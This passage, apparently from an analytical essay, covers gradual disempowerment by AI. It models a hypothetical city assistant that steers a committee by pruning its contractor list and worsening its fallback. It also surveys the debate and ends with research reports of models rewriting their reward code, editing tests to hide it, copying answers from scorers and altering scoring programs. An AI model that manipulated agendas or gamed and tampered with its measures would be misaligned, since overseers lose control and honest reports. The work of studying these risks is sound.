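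The theorem does not limit how many votes this takes, and the number can be large. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, measured the difficulty with a circle called the yolk. In two dimensions, the yolk is the smallest circle that touches every line with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. Its centre is roughly the middle of the electorate. In their model, one vote can move the outcome away from that centre by at most twice the yolk's radius. If the radius is 0.02, moving 0.4 outwards takes at least ten votes, and in practice the proposals may have to swing back and forth across the space. The voters also have to support proposals they like only slightly better than the current policy.

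Feld and colleagues found that outward movement is especially hard if each proposal can differ only a little from the last. This counts against the threat model, at least if the committee votes on every small step. A fairly united committee would be hard to lead to an extreme outcome that way. The assistant avoids this problem because nobody votes on its removals from the register. It might also meet McKelvey's other requirement, knowing what each councillor wants, more easily than a human chair would, since years of minutes and emails could reveal a good deal about those preferences.

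### An agenda that adapts

A human or AI agenda setter may be able to wait for the result of each vote before making the next proposal. Earlier work suggested that voters who look ahead can limit a setter who must announce the whole agenda in advance. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) showed that a setter who adapts to each result can often get around these limits.

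Their example has four policies. The setter prefers w to x, x to y, and y to z. The current policy is z, the setter's least favourite, and there will be three votes. One set of voters that fits the example is:

- Voter 1 prefers z, then w, x and y.
- Voter 2 prefers x, then y, z and w.
- Voter 3 prefers y, then z, w and x.

All three voters prefer z to w, yet they end up with w. In the last round, the setter will propose its favourite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current one. That is y if the current policy is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x. Each remaining round moves the outcome one step along the path from z to y to x to w, so the voters can work out at the first vote where each choice leads. With two rounds left after that vote, they will end up with w if they accept y and with x if they keep z. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they vote for y, and by the same reasoning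 they support x in the second round and w in the third.

They would both rather have kept z, but they cannot count on doing so, because if z survived until the last round, voters 2 and 3 would replace it with y, which voter 1 likes least. The setter needs only the right to make every proposal, not secret information or promises.

Ali and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds, the setter always gets its favourite policy if and only if the problem is "manipulable", meaning that for any other policy there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. This condition almost always holds when policies vary along three or more dimensions. It also holds whenever the setter can attach payments or local favours to a proposal, in which case three rounds are enough under majority rule. A setter who faces a simple question can therefore gain by bundling it with others, even ones that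 everyone considers settled. In the city, an assistant that combined road repairs, school meals and cleaning in one contract would give itself more control over the outcome.

### What happens after a no

Often voters can only accept or reject a single proposal, and if they reject it, an existing arrangement continues. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analysed this case. The setter, who makes the proposal, is typically someone like a school superintendent, who wants a large budget and may sincerely believe the town needs it. The result depends heavily on what the voters get if they reject the proposal.

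For a simple version, let a number from 0 to 1 stand for the share of the city's road work that goes to large national contractors. The median councillor's ideal is 0.5, and the assistant steers towards 0.9. If the committee rejects the proposal, last year's arrangement continues, with a share of 0.45. The median councillor will accept anything at least as close to 0.5 as that, which means anything up to 0.55, so the assistant proposes 0.55. If the fallback were 0.2, she would accept anything up to 0.8, and the assistant would propose 0.8. (A voter who is exactly indifferent says yes in this model.)

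For any fallback q below 0.5, the outcome is 1 − q or the assistant's ideal of 0.9, whichever is lower. A fallback of 0.1 is therefore bad enough for the assistant to get its ideal. If the fallback is between 0.5 and 0.9, the assistant cannot raise the outcome above it, because a majority would reject any further increase. Whenever the outcome is 1 − q, the median councillor ends up as far from her ideal as if she had voted no.

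Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the same effect with an old bridge that a highway department wants to replace. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive the new one that voters will approve. If the old bridge is bad enough, they will approve a sum that every one of them would prefer to be smaller. Letting an agency raise some tax without a vote can leave most voters better off, because the agency can no longer threaten them with no service at all.

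A change in Oregon's school budget rules provided a test. School districts could spend a certain amount without asking the voters, but this amount was calculated from each district's tax base in 1916, and in many districts it was zero or close to it. A district whose voters rejected the budget could therefore lose most of its money. In 1987 the state introduced a safety net that guaranteed each district at least as many dollars as it had spent the previous year. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter?*, found that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

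In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law determines the fallback and the setter cannot change it. In the threat model the setter can change it, so foreclosure increases agenda control. The city's fallback might be to have its own clerks find a contractor. Each clerk who retires without a successor, and each small firm that leaves the register, makes this fallback a little worse. If it falls from 0.45 to 0.2 in steps of 0.01, the outcome rises from 0.55 to 0.8 in steps of the same size. After 25 steps, the assistant has moved the outcome by a quarter of the scale, and the committee has freely approved every contract. Nobody used the fallback during this period, so a report on how often people used each option would show no loss.

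In the setter model, an unused option is worth keeping because it limits what the proposer can ask for. Everyone in this model knows everything from the start, whereas in Arrow and Fisher's model the option's value comes from learning something new.

A proposer does not have to use this power. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) models an AI mediator that drafts compromises for a group. In its simplest version, an agent supports a draft that is closer to its ideal than the status quo is, which is almost the same rule as the median councillor's. A mediator that proposed 0.5 would win her vote with either fallback. That result is good for the committee, but it depends on the mediator's goal, because 0.8 could also have passed.

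### Why a sensible superior approves proposals unread

So far the voters have known what they were voting on. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), explains why people in charge often don't, and why this can be reasonable. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A superior with formal authority over a subordinate's proposals can always reverse them, but she usually won't if the subordinate knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

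In the model, a superior and a subordinate can choose one of several projects that look alike at first. Some would be bad enough that nobody would choose blindly. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and a higher E costs her more time. The subordinate learns it with probability e. If the superior knows, she picks her favourite project, worth B to her. If only the subordinate knows, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well their interests agree. Her expected payoff is:

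> E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of learning

With invented values of B = 100, E = 0.2, e = 0.9 and α = 0.7, the superior expects 20 from the cases she understands and 50.4 from the ones she approves unread, before the cost of learning. If she rejected everything she had not checked herself, she would expect only the 20. She therefore approves the subordinate's proposals unread, and his choice prevails 72 percent of the time, although she could overrule any of them.

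A better adviser gives the superior less reason to check. Becoming informed about a project is worth B × (1 − eα) to her, which is 37 with the numbers above. If the adviser always knew the answer and α rose to 0.9, becoming informed would be worth only 10. She loses most of her control even though she checks exactly as much as is worth her while, so this is not automation bias.

Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions, and having several superiors who each get only part of the benefit of intervening. A committee of five busy part-time councillors fits the description well. The shift also has an advantage, because a subordinate who expects to get his way will put more effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole conclude that, in a sense, the best organisations always operate with some overload.

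Some of the model's assumptions may not hold for an AI adviser. The main version assumes that the subordinate's favourite project always brings the superior some benefit, so she can safely approve it unread. It also assumes that she knows how well their interests agree. If an assistant's inflated savings reports convinced the committee that α was 0.9 when it was 0.5, the councillors would think a check was worth 10 when it was worth 50 (with e at 1). Metric capture can thus reduce checking even if no one becomes careless. The subordinate also decides which of his findings to pass on, and he may tell the superior less if he expects her to use the information to overrule him.

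### Counting the coalitions that can decide

In the April 2026 RAND report, Moon and Boudreaux bring these kinds of influence into one framework, which starts from decisive coalitions. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would stop it from being decisive. The city's five-member committee has ten minimal coalitions, one for each possible group of three members.

Three proposed metrics track who holds decision-making power: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The proposal also identifies three mechanisms by which people lose power. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power and change the make-up of the decisive coalitions. The third mechanism is agenda control, which the city's assistant already has.

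An invented example, not from the RAND report, shows how AI enfranchisement changes the third metric. AI systems take over the five-member committee's seats one by one, while the majority rule stays the same.

| AI seats | Minimal coalitions with only humans | Mixed minimal coalitions | Minimal coalitions with only AI systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
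| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The smallest winning coalition has three members in every row, so its size alone would not show any change. The number of all-human coalitions falls fastest at the start, with six of the ten lost when an AI system takes the first seat. Three people who agree can still decide everything until the third seat goes, after which no group of people can decide anything without an AI system. Even then, nine of the ten coalitions include at least one person, so someone who checked only whether humans were involved would be reassured.

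Disenfranchisement changes the size of the minimal coalitions rather than their composition. If the city abolished two seats because the assistant now did most of the work, three councillors would remain, and any two of them could decide. All three minimal coalitions would be human, so the composition would look as good as before, but the minimal size would have fallen from three to two and two people would have lost their say altogether.

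Agenda control is harder to detect by counting coalitions, because all ten still consist only of humans, however short the list. One remedy is to ask which groups could bring about a particular result. Any three councillors can choose a firm on the shortlist, but choosing a firm that the assistant has left off, and that the committee cannot add by itself, takes three councillors and the assistant. That firm still has ten minimal coalitions, but each has four members, including the assistant. Somebody has to know that the unlisted firm exists to notice this difference. In his interview with RAND, Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three mechanisms because people would not know about the options the AI had excluded.

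In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and measure how far the process has gone against it. The extreme case would be an AI system that decided everything alone. But having a single minimal coalition is not always bad, and the number of coalitions means little unless one also knows who is in them. A committee that decides only by unanimous vote also has just one, made up of all its members. If they are all people, nobody has lost power to a machine, though the committee can still get stuck.

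Real organisations rarely publish a list of their decisive coalitions. Boudreaux suggests tracking simpler signs over time, such as how often people override an AI recommendation, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of task the system handles. The override rate is ambiguous because, in the model of real authority, it falls both when an adviser's interests come to match those of its superiors and when the superiors stop checking its advice. The city could distinguish these cases by paying someone to examine a random sample of contracts thoroughly and count how many the committee should have overruled.

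### When people are still working out what they want

In all these models, people know what they want. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, considers decisions where they do not, such as choosing a career or a direction for a community. Ji takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for big decisions that change the person who makes them, cannot be undone, and mean giving up another life the person could have led. Opting differs from selecting an option on a list, from "converting", in which someone else pushes a person into new values, and from "drifting", in which a person enters a future through inertia or procedure.

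The illusion of opting arises when a choice looks meaningful but the person has lost some of the ability to understand, question and revise it. More options do not necessarily help, since a system can rank a hundred careers and still make one seem the only responsible choice. The person who accepts it may feel no pressure. Ji adds that a predicted probability of success can make the future seem more settled than it is, because it does not capture what living that life would mean to the person.

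One of Ji's cases is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work, claimed to be negotiating a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and told him where in his town to meet an agent to sign it. Nobody came, and he took more than five hundred printed pages of the conversation by train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou. Ji admits that this case is extreme, and it involves plain deception. A closer fit is the student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also reducing the simple programming work that graduates used to start with.

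Ji asks that AI systems admit the limits of prediction, fit their guidance to people's actual circumstances, and acknowledge and repair lost alternatives when a recommended path fails. The argument is philosophical and would be hard to turn into a metric like those in the RAND report. Drifting is also much older than AI, since plenty of people entered their parents' trade without confronting the choice. Ji's account is useful here mainly because it covers something the coalition counts leave out. It is closer to Lukes than to Bachrach and Baratz, because the list of options may be complete and the problem is how people came to want the option at the top.

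### Rejecting the list, asking for more, or asking someone else

People who are given a list of options can reject it, ask for a longer one, or consult a different adviser, and the models give some idea of when these responses work.

How much the median councillor gains from being able to reject an offer depends on the fallback. With a fallback of 0.5 in the road example, she can refuse everything and lose nothing. With a fallback of 0.2, she can refuse 0.8 and ask for a better offer, but if there is a last round and the assistant controls it, the assistant can wait until then and offer 0.8 again. Romer and Rosenthal similarly argue that voters can't get the median outcome by holding out for it when only one party can make proposals.

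The results of Ali and colleagues also depend on a deadline, such as the end of a budget year. In earlier models they cite, reconsideration can go on forever and the setter has much less power. A setter does best with a moderate number of rounds, and has reason to invent a deadline if there isn't one. A committee told on Friday that a contract must go out by Monday might ask who set the deadline.

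Asking for the full register works better, because it lets the councillors propose something themselves. The setter model can be extended to this case. Suppose the median councillor can find a firm at exactly 0.5, her ideal, with an effort that she dislikes as much as moving 0.1 away from that ideal. She will then reject any offer above 0.6 and search for herself, even with a fallback of 0.2. The assistant's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1, which equals the effort of searching. If the clerks who knew the firms have left and the effort rises to 0.25, the assistant can get 0.75. In either case, she will search only if she suspects that something is missing.

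A rival adviser can remove the advantage completely, but this depends on what the rival wants. If one adviser wants 0.9 and the other wants 0.1, each has a reason to make an offer slightly closer to the median councillor's ideal than the other's, and both end up offering 0.5. If both want 0.9, neither has a reason to undercut the other, and with a fallback of 0.2 both offer the committee 0.8. A second assistant built on the same AI model may have the same target as the first and so add no useful competition. If each adviser cared only about having its own proposal chosen, even two identical advisers would compete until both offered 0.5.

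The committee may not need a full second proposal. Lupia (1992) studied voters who are unsure what the agenda setter wants and know less about the proposal than about the status quo, but who can see credible endorsements. In the road example, suppose everyone knows that a local builders' association has an ideal of 0.4. With a fallback of 0.2, it will endorse only proposals between 0.2 and 0.6. The median councillor prefers all of these to the fallback, so she can safely vote for any proposal the association endorses without reading the contract. A refusal to endorse is less informative, because the association would also oppose 0.7, which she would accept. This shortcut works only if the endorser has examined the proposal and the councillors know the endorser's interests. If the association relies on the assistant's summary, its endorsement adds no independent information.

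## The argument that the loss becomes irreversible, and its critics

Most ways of getting around the city's assistant depend on somebody it does not influence, and a single city can usually find such people, for example by hiring a clerk from the next town. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken all these sources of help together, in every town and at every level of government, until nobody is left who could reverse the change. The threat model does not depend on this much larger claim.

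### The premises

Restated as numbered premises, with a note in brackets on the support for each, the argument is:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, customers and audiences. (Mostly empirical.)
2. AI will become able to replace people in nearly all of these roles. (Conjecture.)
3. Competition will punish firms and governments that hold back. (Empirical as a tendency, conjecture at the strength the argument needs.)
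4. Institutions that no longer need people will serve them less well. (Conjecture, with some evidence from oil-rich states.)
5. Economy, culture and state will weaken one another's defences instead of correcting one another. (Conjecture, with historical examples.)
6. People will therefore lose influence that they cannot win back. (Conjecture.)

The argument does not require an AI system that wants power. Each system may do exactly what its owner asks.

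Institutions' need for people is easy to document. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of economic output, and the share that pays for labour has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. It is harder to show that this need is why institutions treat people well. Slave plantations depended completely on their workers without treating them well. Being necessary gives people influence only if they can withhold something, by striking, moving away or refusing to pay.

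The best evidence about governments that stop needing their citizens comes from states that depend on oil revenue. They collect little tax, can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and have less reason to listen to everyone else. Norway is an exception, although it was already a democracy when it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily. Pensioners are harder for the argument to explain. Most of them no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to offend them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose its force once people in general contribute little, since taking rights away would then do governments less harm, but no country has yet tested this prediction.

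Competition works largely through cost. A firm can copy an AI worker for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train, and governments tax and regulate human labour far more than machine labour. Rival states put similar pressure on governments. But the argument holds only if this pressure is so strong that those who hold back from using AI give in or disappear. If holding back only means earning a little less, many will still do it.

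Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check, because firms can influence governments just as easily as governments can regulate firms. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Even a well-meant attempt to fix a problem in one area can move it to another. If wages collapsed, the government could tax AI profits to pay everyone an income. This would cover people's basic needs, but the government would control their income and would no longer rely on them for taxes.

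### What could block the way back

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper mainly about national security, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) include a short passage headed "Erosion of Control" on why people could not reverse the result if they disliked it. They describe a series of small, apparently sensible decisions, each of which saves time or money, that together leave people with only a marginal role in their own economy.

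One obstacle is lost skill. People who no longer run things forget how to run them, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that this loss can start before a machine does any of the work. A student who expects AI to take over translation will not train as a translator, and firms that expect the same will not train her. The resulting shortage of translators then makes AI necessary. Researchers can measure how working with AI affects someone's skill, but they cannot measure the skill people would have gained in careers they never started.

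Dependence is a separate obstacle to reversing the loss, because work grows to match what the machines can do. Once AI manages supply chains that no human could follow, firms need more AI to keep pace, and returning to human management would shrink the economy. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense cost.

The cost of removal also grows with time. Suppose going back costs a city 10 after one year and 10 more for each further year, and the city would pay at most 40 to be rid of the harm. A city that discovers the harm in year three will pay 30 and go back, but one that discovers the same harm in year six would have to pay 60 and so will not. Metric capture makes this outcome more likely because it delays the discovery.

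People could also lose political standing, because a government that needs neither their taxes nor their military service has less reason to listen when they ask to go back. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". By then, he said, people would have no other options, and the AI workforce, which might not want to go back, would be powerful enough to stop them. RAND's framework of decisive coalitions instead places the point of no return where a single minimal coalition decides everything.

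With enough time and money, people can overcome lost skill, dependence and cost. Countries have rebuilt ruined industries within a generation, though usually with engineers who remembered the old ones. The claim that the loss would be permanent therefore rests mostly on people losing political power, since people whom nobody obeys cannot order the rebuilding. Owning property may not protect them from losing that power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were rich at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats lost it to other people, and many of them stayed comfortable.

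### With a crash or without one

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. In her example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, faked videos and propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have suffered for a month after the same attack and then repaired the damage.

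Gradual disempowerment may never include a day on which things visibly go wrong, as Kasirzadeh's scenario does. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, the economy grows, crime falls and people may be richer than they are today, but their influence over all of it shrinks. In a harsher version, people can no longer afford land, energy or food, but prices could rise to that point gradually, without a crisis.

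The difference matters to anyone designing an alarm, because one that detects visible breakdowns could miss the quiet ending. In the city, the accumulative ending might be a winter of floods in which the last few contractors go bankrupt and nobody can mend the roads. In the quiet ending, the roads are excellent, reported savings grow every year, and the committee still meets monthly, but only to approve the first name on the list.

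Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 quickly grew from a regional problem into a global emergency. This explains how a collapse could spread everywhere but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, defends a similar position more cautiously. He argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together they will do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, and that the total could be catastrophic. He claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, as NASA studies how a mission might fail, and he deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong.

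Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes two failures, one of which happens without a crash. In that one, institutions become very good at whatever they can measure. Police forces reduce reported crime, which is easier than reducing actual crime, and investors listen to advisers who manipulate them into thinking their money has had an effect. For a while, people notice such problems and improve the measures. Eventually this work also becomes too complex for them, so they hand it to AI, and the system that should correct the measures is itself optimizing for a measure. This is metric capture across a whole society. Christiano thinks there may be no single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

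In Christiano's other story, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence. They behave well as long as good behaviour brings them more influence. Once society could no longer recover from much of its automation failing at once, they have less reason to behave well. A war or natural disaster could then set off such a failure. He adds that people who are good at catching small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may never find the will to act.

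Christiano presents both stories as results of failing to solve intent alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Kulveit and colleagues think their scenario could happen even if developers solve that problem.

### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks that such scenarios treat people as onlookers. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026, he objects that every feedback loop in the accounts by Kulveit's group and by Kasirzadeh makes the danger worse, and that people's anger never slows anything down. But workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be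 better at organising. They also react to what they believe is happening, so layoffs that have nothing to do with AI can still lead people to join a movement against it.

Jedlička goes further and suggests that the forecast could be self-defeating. If enough people act on the expectation of extremely powerful AI, they may change how companies build and use it before it arrives. He calls this a "social singularity". In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* brought the warning about gradual disempowerment to a general audience.

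Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate. They say people would probably try to use the state and public opinion to protect their economic position, while companies used their growing wealth to influence both. They also say people can still intervene, so they are describing where current incentives lead if nobody changes them.

The history of resistance supports the argument that the loss becomes irreversible about as much as it supports Jedlička's criticism. He grants that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Workers who later won unions and shorter hours could stop the factories, and the Hollywood writers won limits on AI because the studios still needed scripts. If resistance depends on being able to withhold work, it has to come early. His criticism is therefore strong for the present, when people can withhold a great deal, and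 weaker for the later stages of the scenario. He also acknowledges that some paths may end in disempowerment and that a failed uprising can strengthen what it attacked.

He also objects that a uniform global loss is less likely because AI will spread at different speeds and under different rules from country to country. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy and public debate, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back may fall behind, so the most powerful economies could end up in the states whose people have the least power. But many small, lightly armed countries have survived for generations beside much stronger neighbours, and a single society that kept its skills could help others to recover theirs.

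### Slow adoption and ordinary control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question both the pace of change assumed in this argument and its account of control. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, however fast the models improve, because organisations, laws and habits limit how quickly people can put an invention to use. Adoption is even slower in settings where mistakes can kill people.

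They also expect people to stay in charge. As machines take over tasks, more human work will consist of specifying, monitoring and limiting what the machines do, and firms have their own reasons to pay for this because an uncontrolled system is bad for business. Engineers already use audits, restricted permissions and automatic cut-outs to control other risky systems, and these methods don't require people to read every output.

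Driverless taxis fit this account well. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, notes that Waymo spent over a decade on its cars before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and that it began in suburban Phoenix, where the roads are new and laid out in a grid and the weather is predictably sunny. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

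But Skorburg notes that companies released AI agents built on language models while the agents' reliability lagged far behind their capability. Choosing road contractors also puts no one in immediate danger, so the caution that slowed driverless cars might not slow a purchasing assistant.

Slow adoption helps only if people use the extra time. If the city's register took ten years to shrink instead of one, councillors would have more chances to notice, but more of the old clerks would also have retired. Skorburg thinks the unreliability of today's agents protects people, for now, from a sudden takeover. He worries more about how companies will make AI reliable, because most of the ways he foresees involve rebuilding human work around AI.

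The point about control addresses only part of the original argument. A company with perfect control of its AI can still use it to replace workers, who then lose their bargaining power. Narayanan and Kapoor count inequality and the concentration of power among the serious risks, and treat them as matters for public policy, as with earlier technologies. This is a good answer as long as governments still have reasons to respond to the people affected, which Kulveit's group doubts.

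### Assistants that warn people

Another objection assumes that alignment succeeds. Suppose everyone has an AI adviser that works for them, understands politics and economics better than any human expert, and tells the truth. This adviser would notice the register shrinking in February. It could explain to voters what they stood to lose, find others with the same interest, and draft a law to stop it. The scenario depends on people failing to notice the loss or failing to organize a joint response, and a good adviser would make both failures less likely. Even people who had lost skills could ask it how to regain them.

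Kulveit and colleagues share some of this hope, since they also propose AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But they warn that society can drift away from what people want while each AI system follows its local instructions. A game shows how this could happen even with perfect advice. Two cities compete for employers. If both keep people in charge of purchasing, each gets 10. If both hand everything to AI, each gets 6. If only one hands over, it gets 12 and the other gets 4. An honest adviser will tell its city that it does better by handing over, whatever the other city does. Both cities follow this advice and, despite being fully informed, each gets 6 instead of 10.

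The advisers could rescue the cities by negotiating a contract that binds both, and each would then get 10. So the objection holds only if assistants help people make agreements and some authority enforces them. Two cities in one country have such an authority, but rival states often do not.

A loyal assistant might also slow the changes of mind that a warning should produce. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model people whose values respond both to their circumstances and to their assistants. Experience pulls a person's values towards whatever suits the circumstances, at a rate w. The assistant pulls them towards its own picture of that person's values, at a rate α. It updates this picture at a rate λ, so the picture is always somewhat out of date. If circumstances change at a steady speed v and everyone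 is in the same position, then, leaving out random fluctuations, the equations settle at a constant gap between people's values and the ones that would suit their circumstances:

> gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without the assistant's influence, the gap is v / w. With α = 0.3 and λ = 0.1, it is four times that size. If the assistant learns faster, with λ = 0.6, it is only one and a half times that size. People in the model use an assistant more when its picture matches their present values, even if neither still fits the world. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

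The result depends on the assistant only pulling people towards who they used to be. An assistant that told its user the world had changed would pull the other way and could shrink the gap. However, companies may not build or sell that kind of assistant, because customers may prefer one that agrees with them.

### Surveys of experts

No one appears to have surveyed experts about gradual disempowerment itself. The closest study is *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which went to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020 and received 75 replies. It asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. One was Christiano's scenario in which AI systems pursue "easy-to-measure goals, rather than the goals humans actually care about" and people permanently lose some influence over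 the future. Another was his scenario in which influence-seeking systems fail catastrophically.

The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 percent, and for "other" it was 20 percent. These figures assume that an AI catastrophe happens. Someone who thought a catastrophe had a 5 percent chance of happening, and gave the quiet story 10 percent of that, would put the story's overall chance at half a percent. Respondents also disagreed widely, and each scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one of them. On a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain), their median confidence in their own answers was 2. Most of the "other" scenarios they described had never appeared in print. They answered more than four years before Kulveit's group published its argument.

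In a larger and more famous series of surveys, the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the third survey, half of the respondents answered 5 percent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises this framing. For this section, the problem is that the question combines extinction with disempowerment and does not separate fast from slow, so nobody can tell how much of the 5 percent reflects a gradual loss.

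Some people have given much higher figures. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who wrote in 2024 that humanity faces an additional 50 percent chance of going extinct by gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040.

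## Experiments on AI systems that game or change their own measures

Forecasts like Critch's rest mostly on judgement. Metric capture is easier to study, because a researcher needs only an AI system, a task and a score.

People gamed measures long before AI. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation, known as *Goodhart's law*, its popular form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The psychologist Donald Campbell went further in 1976 with what is now called *Campbell's law*. He wrote that the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will corrupt the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was a crackdown on crime under President Nixon,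 which mainly changed the crime figures because police left some crimes unrecorded and filed others under less serious headings.

Goodhart's law can apply even when no one cheats. In the city, low prices may once have been a sign of careful buying, but they stop being one when the council rewards them, because careless buyers can get low prices too. The assistant's inflated forecasts are closer to Campbell's law.

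A system that searches harder for improvements can make matters worse. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, model a population that repeatedly chooses between two actions. The best share of the population to choose the first action is p, the probability that it will pay off. If the actual share is f, the growth lost is:

> loss = p × log(p / f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

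The system generates variants of itself and keeps those that an evaluator scores highest. Suppose the right share is 0.7, someone has wrongly set the evaluator to 0.3, and the system starts at 0.6. As the system moves towards 0.3, the loss measured by the evaluator falls from 0.18 to zero, while the real loss rises from 0.02 to 0.34. Trying more variants only makes the system reach 0.3 sooner. Lo and Zhao add that real results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

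An AI system can raise its score without doing better work in four ways. It can exploit a flawed measure, alter the measurement, influence the judge, or write the measure itself. The first is ordinary reward hacking, but it matters for metric capture because a system that learns to exploit a score may later change it.

### From flattery to changing the reward

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this progression in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game, starting with easy ones. It could earn reward first by giving answers that matched users' politics, then by flattering someone's work, and then by altering a checklist to hide unfinished tasks.

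The researchers then gave the model a harmless request along with files that appeared to include the code for its own reward, a situation they had never trained it on. The model rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts. In seven of those cases, it also changed tests that might have exposed the edit. A version of the model that had not gone through the series never rewrote the reward code in 100,000 attempts. Retraining the model not to game the early tasks made the behaviour rarer but did not eliminate it.

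The experiment moves from influencing the judge through flattery to altering the measurement through the false checklist and the rewritten reward. But the rate was tiny, and the researchers had built every stage to reward gaming. The result therefore shows that such a progression can happen, but doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary training.

### Cheating by frontier models

A year later, models were cheating on tests that were not designed to encourage it. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do on their own, had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how several models got impossibly high scores anyway, and focuses on OpenAI's o3. In some runs, models exploited the measure by copying a correct answer stored in the scoring program, and in others they altered the measure by changing the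 program itself.

An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on METR's main set of software tasks. On a second set, about AI research, it cheated in about 30 percent of runs, more than 43 times as often. On one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR thinks one reason may be that the model could read the whole scoring function in the second set, though those tasks were also harder. If access to the scoring function did contribute, publishing exactly how a score works can encourage cheating, even though openness about measures is usually good.

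o3 sometimes planned to cheat even though it understood what people wanted. METR asked it ten times whether one of its plans fitted the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knows of only one case of similar behaviour among its human testers, even though it paid them more for better scores. However, the testers had other ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

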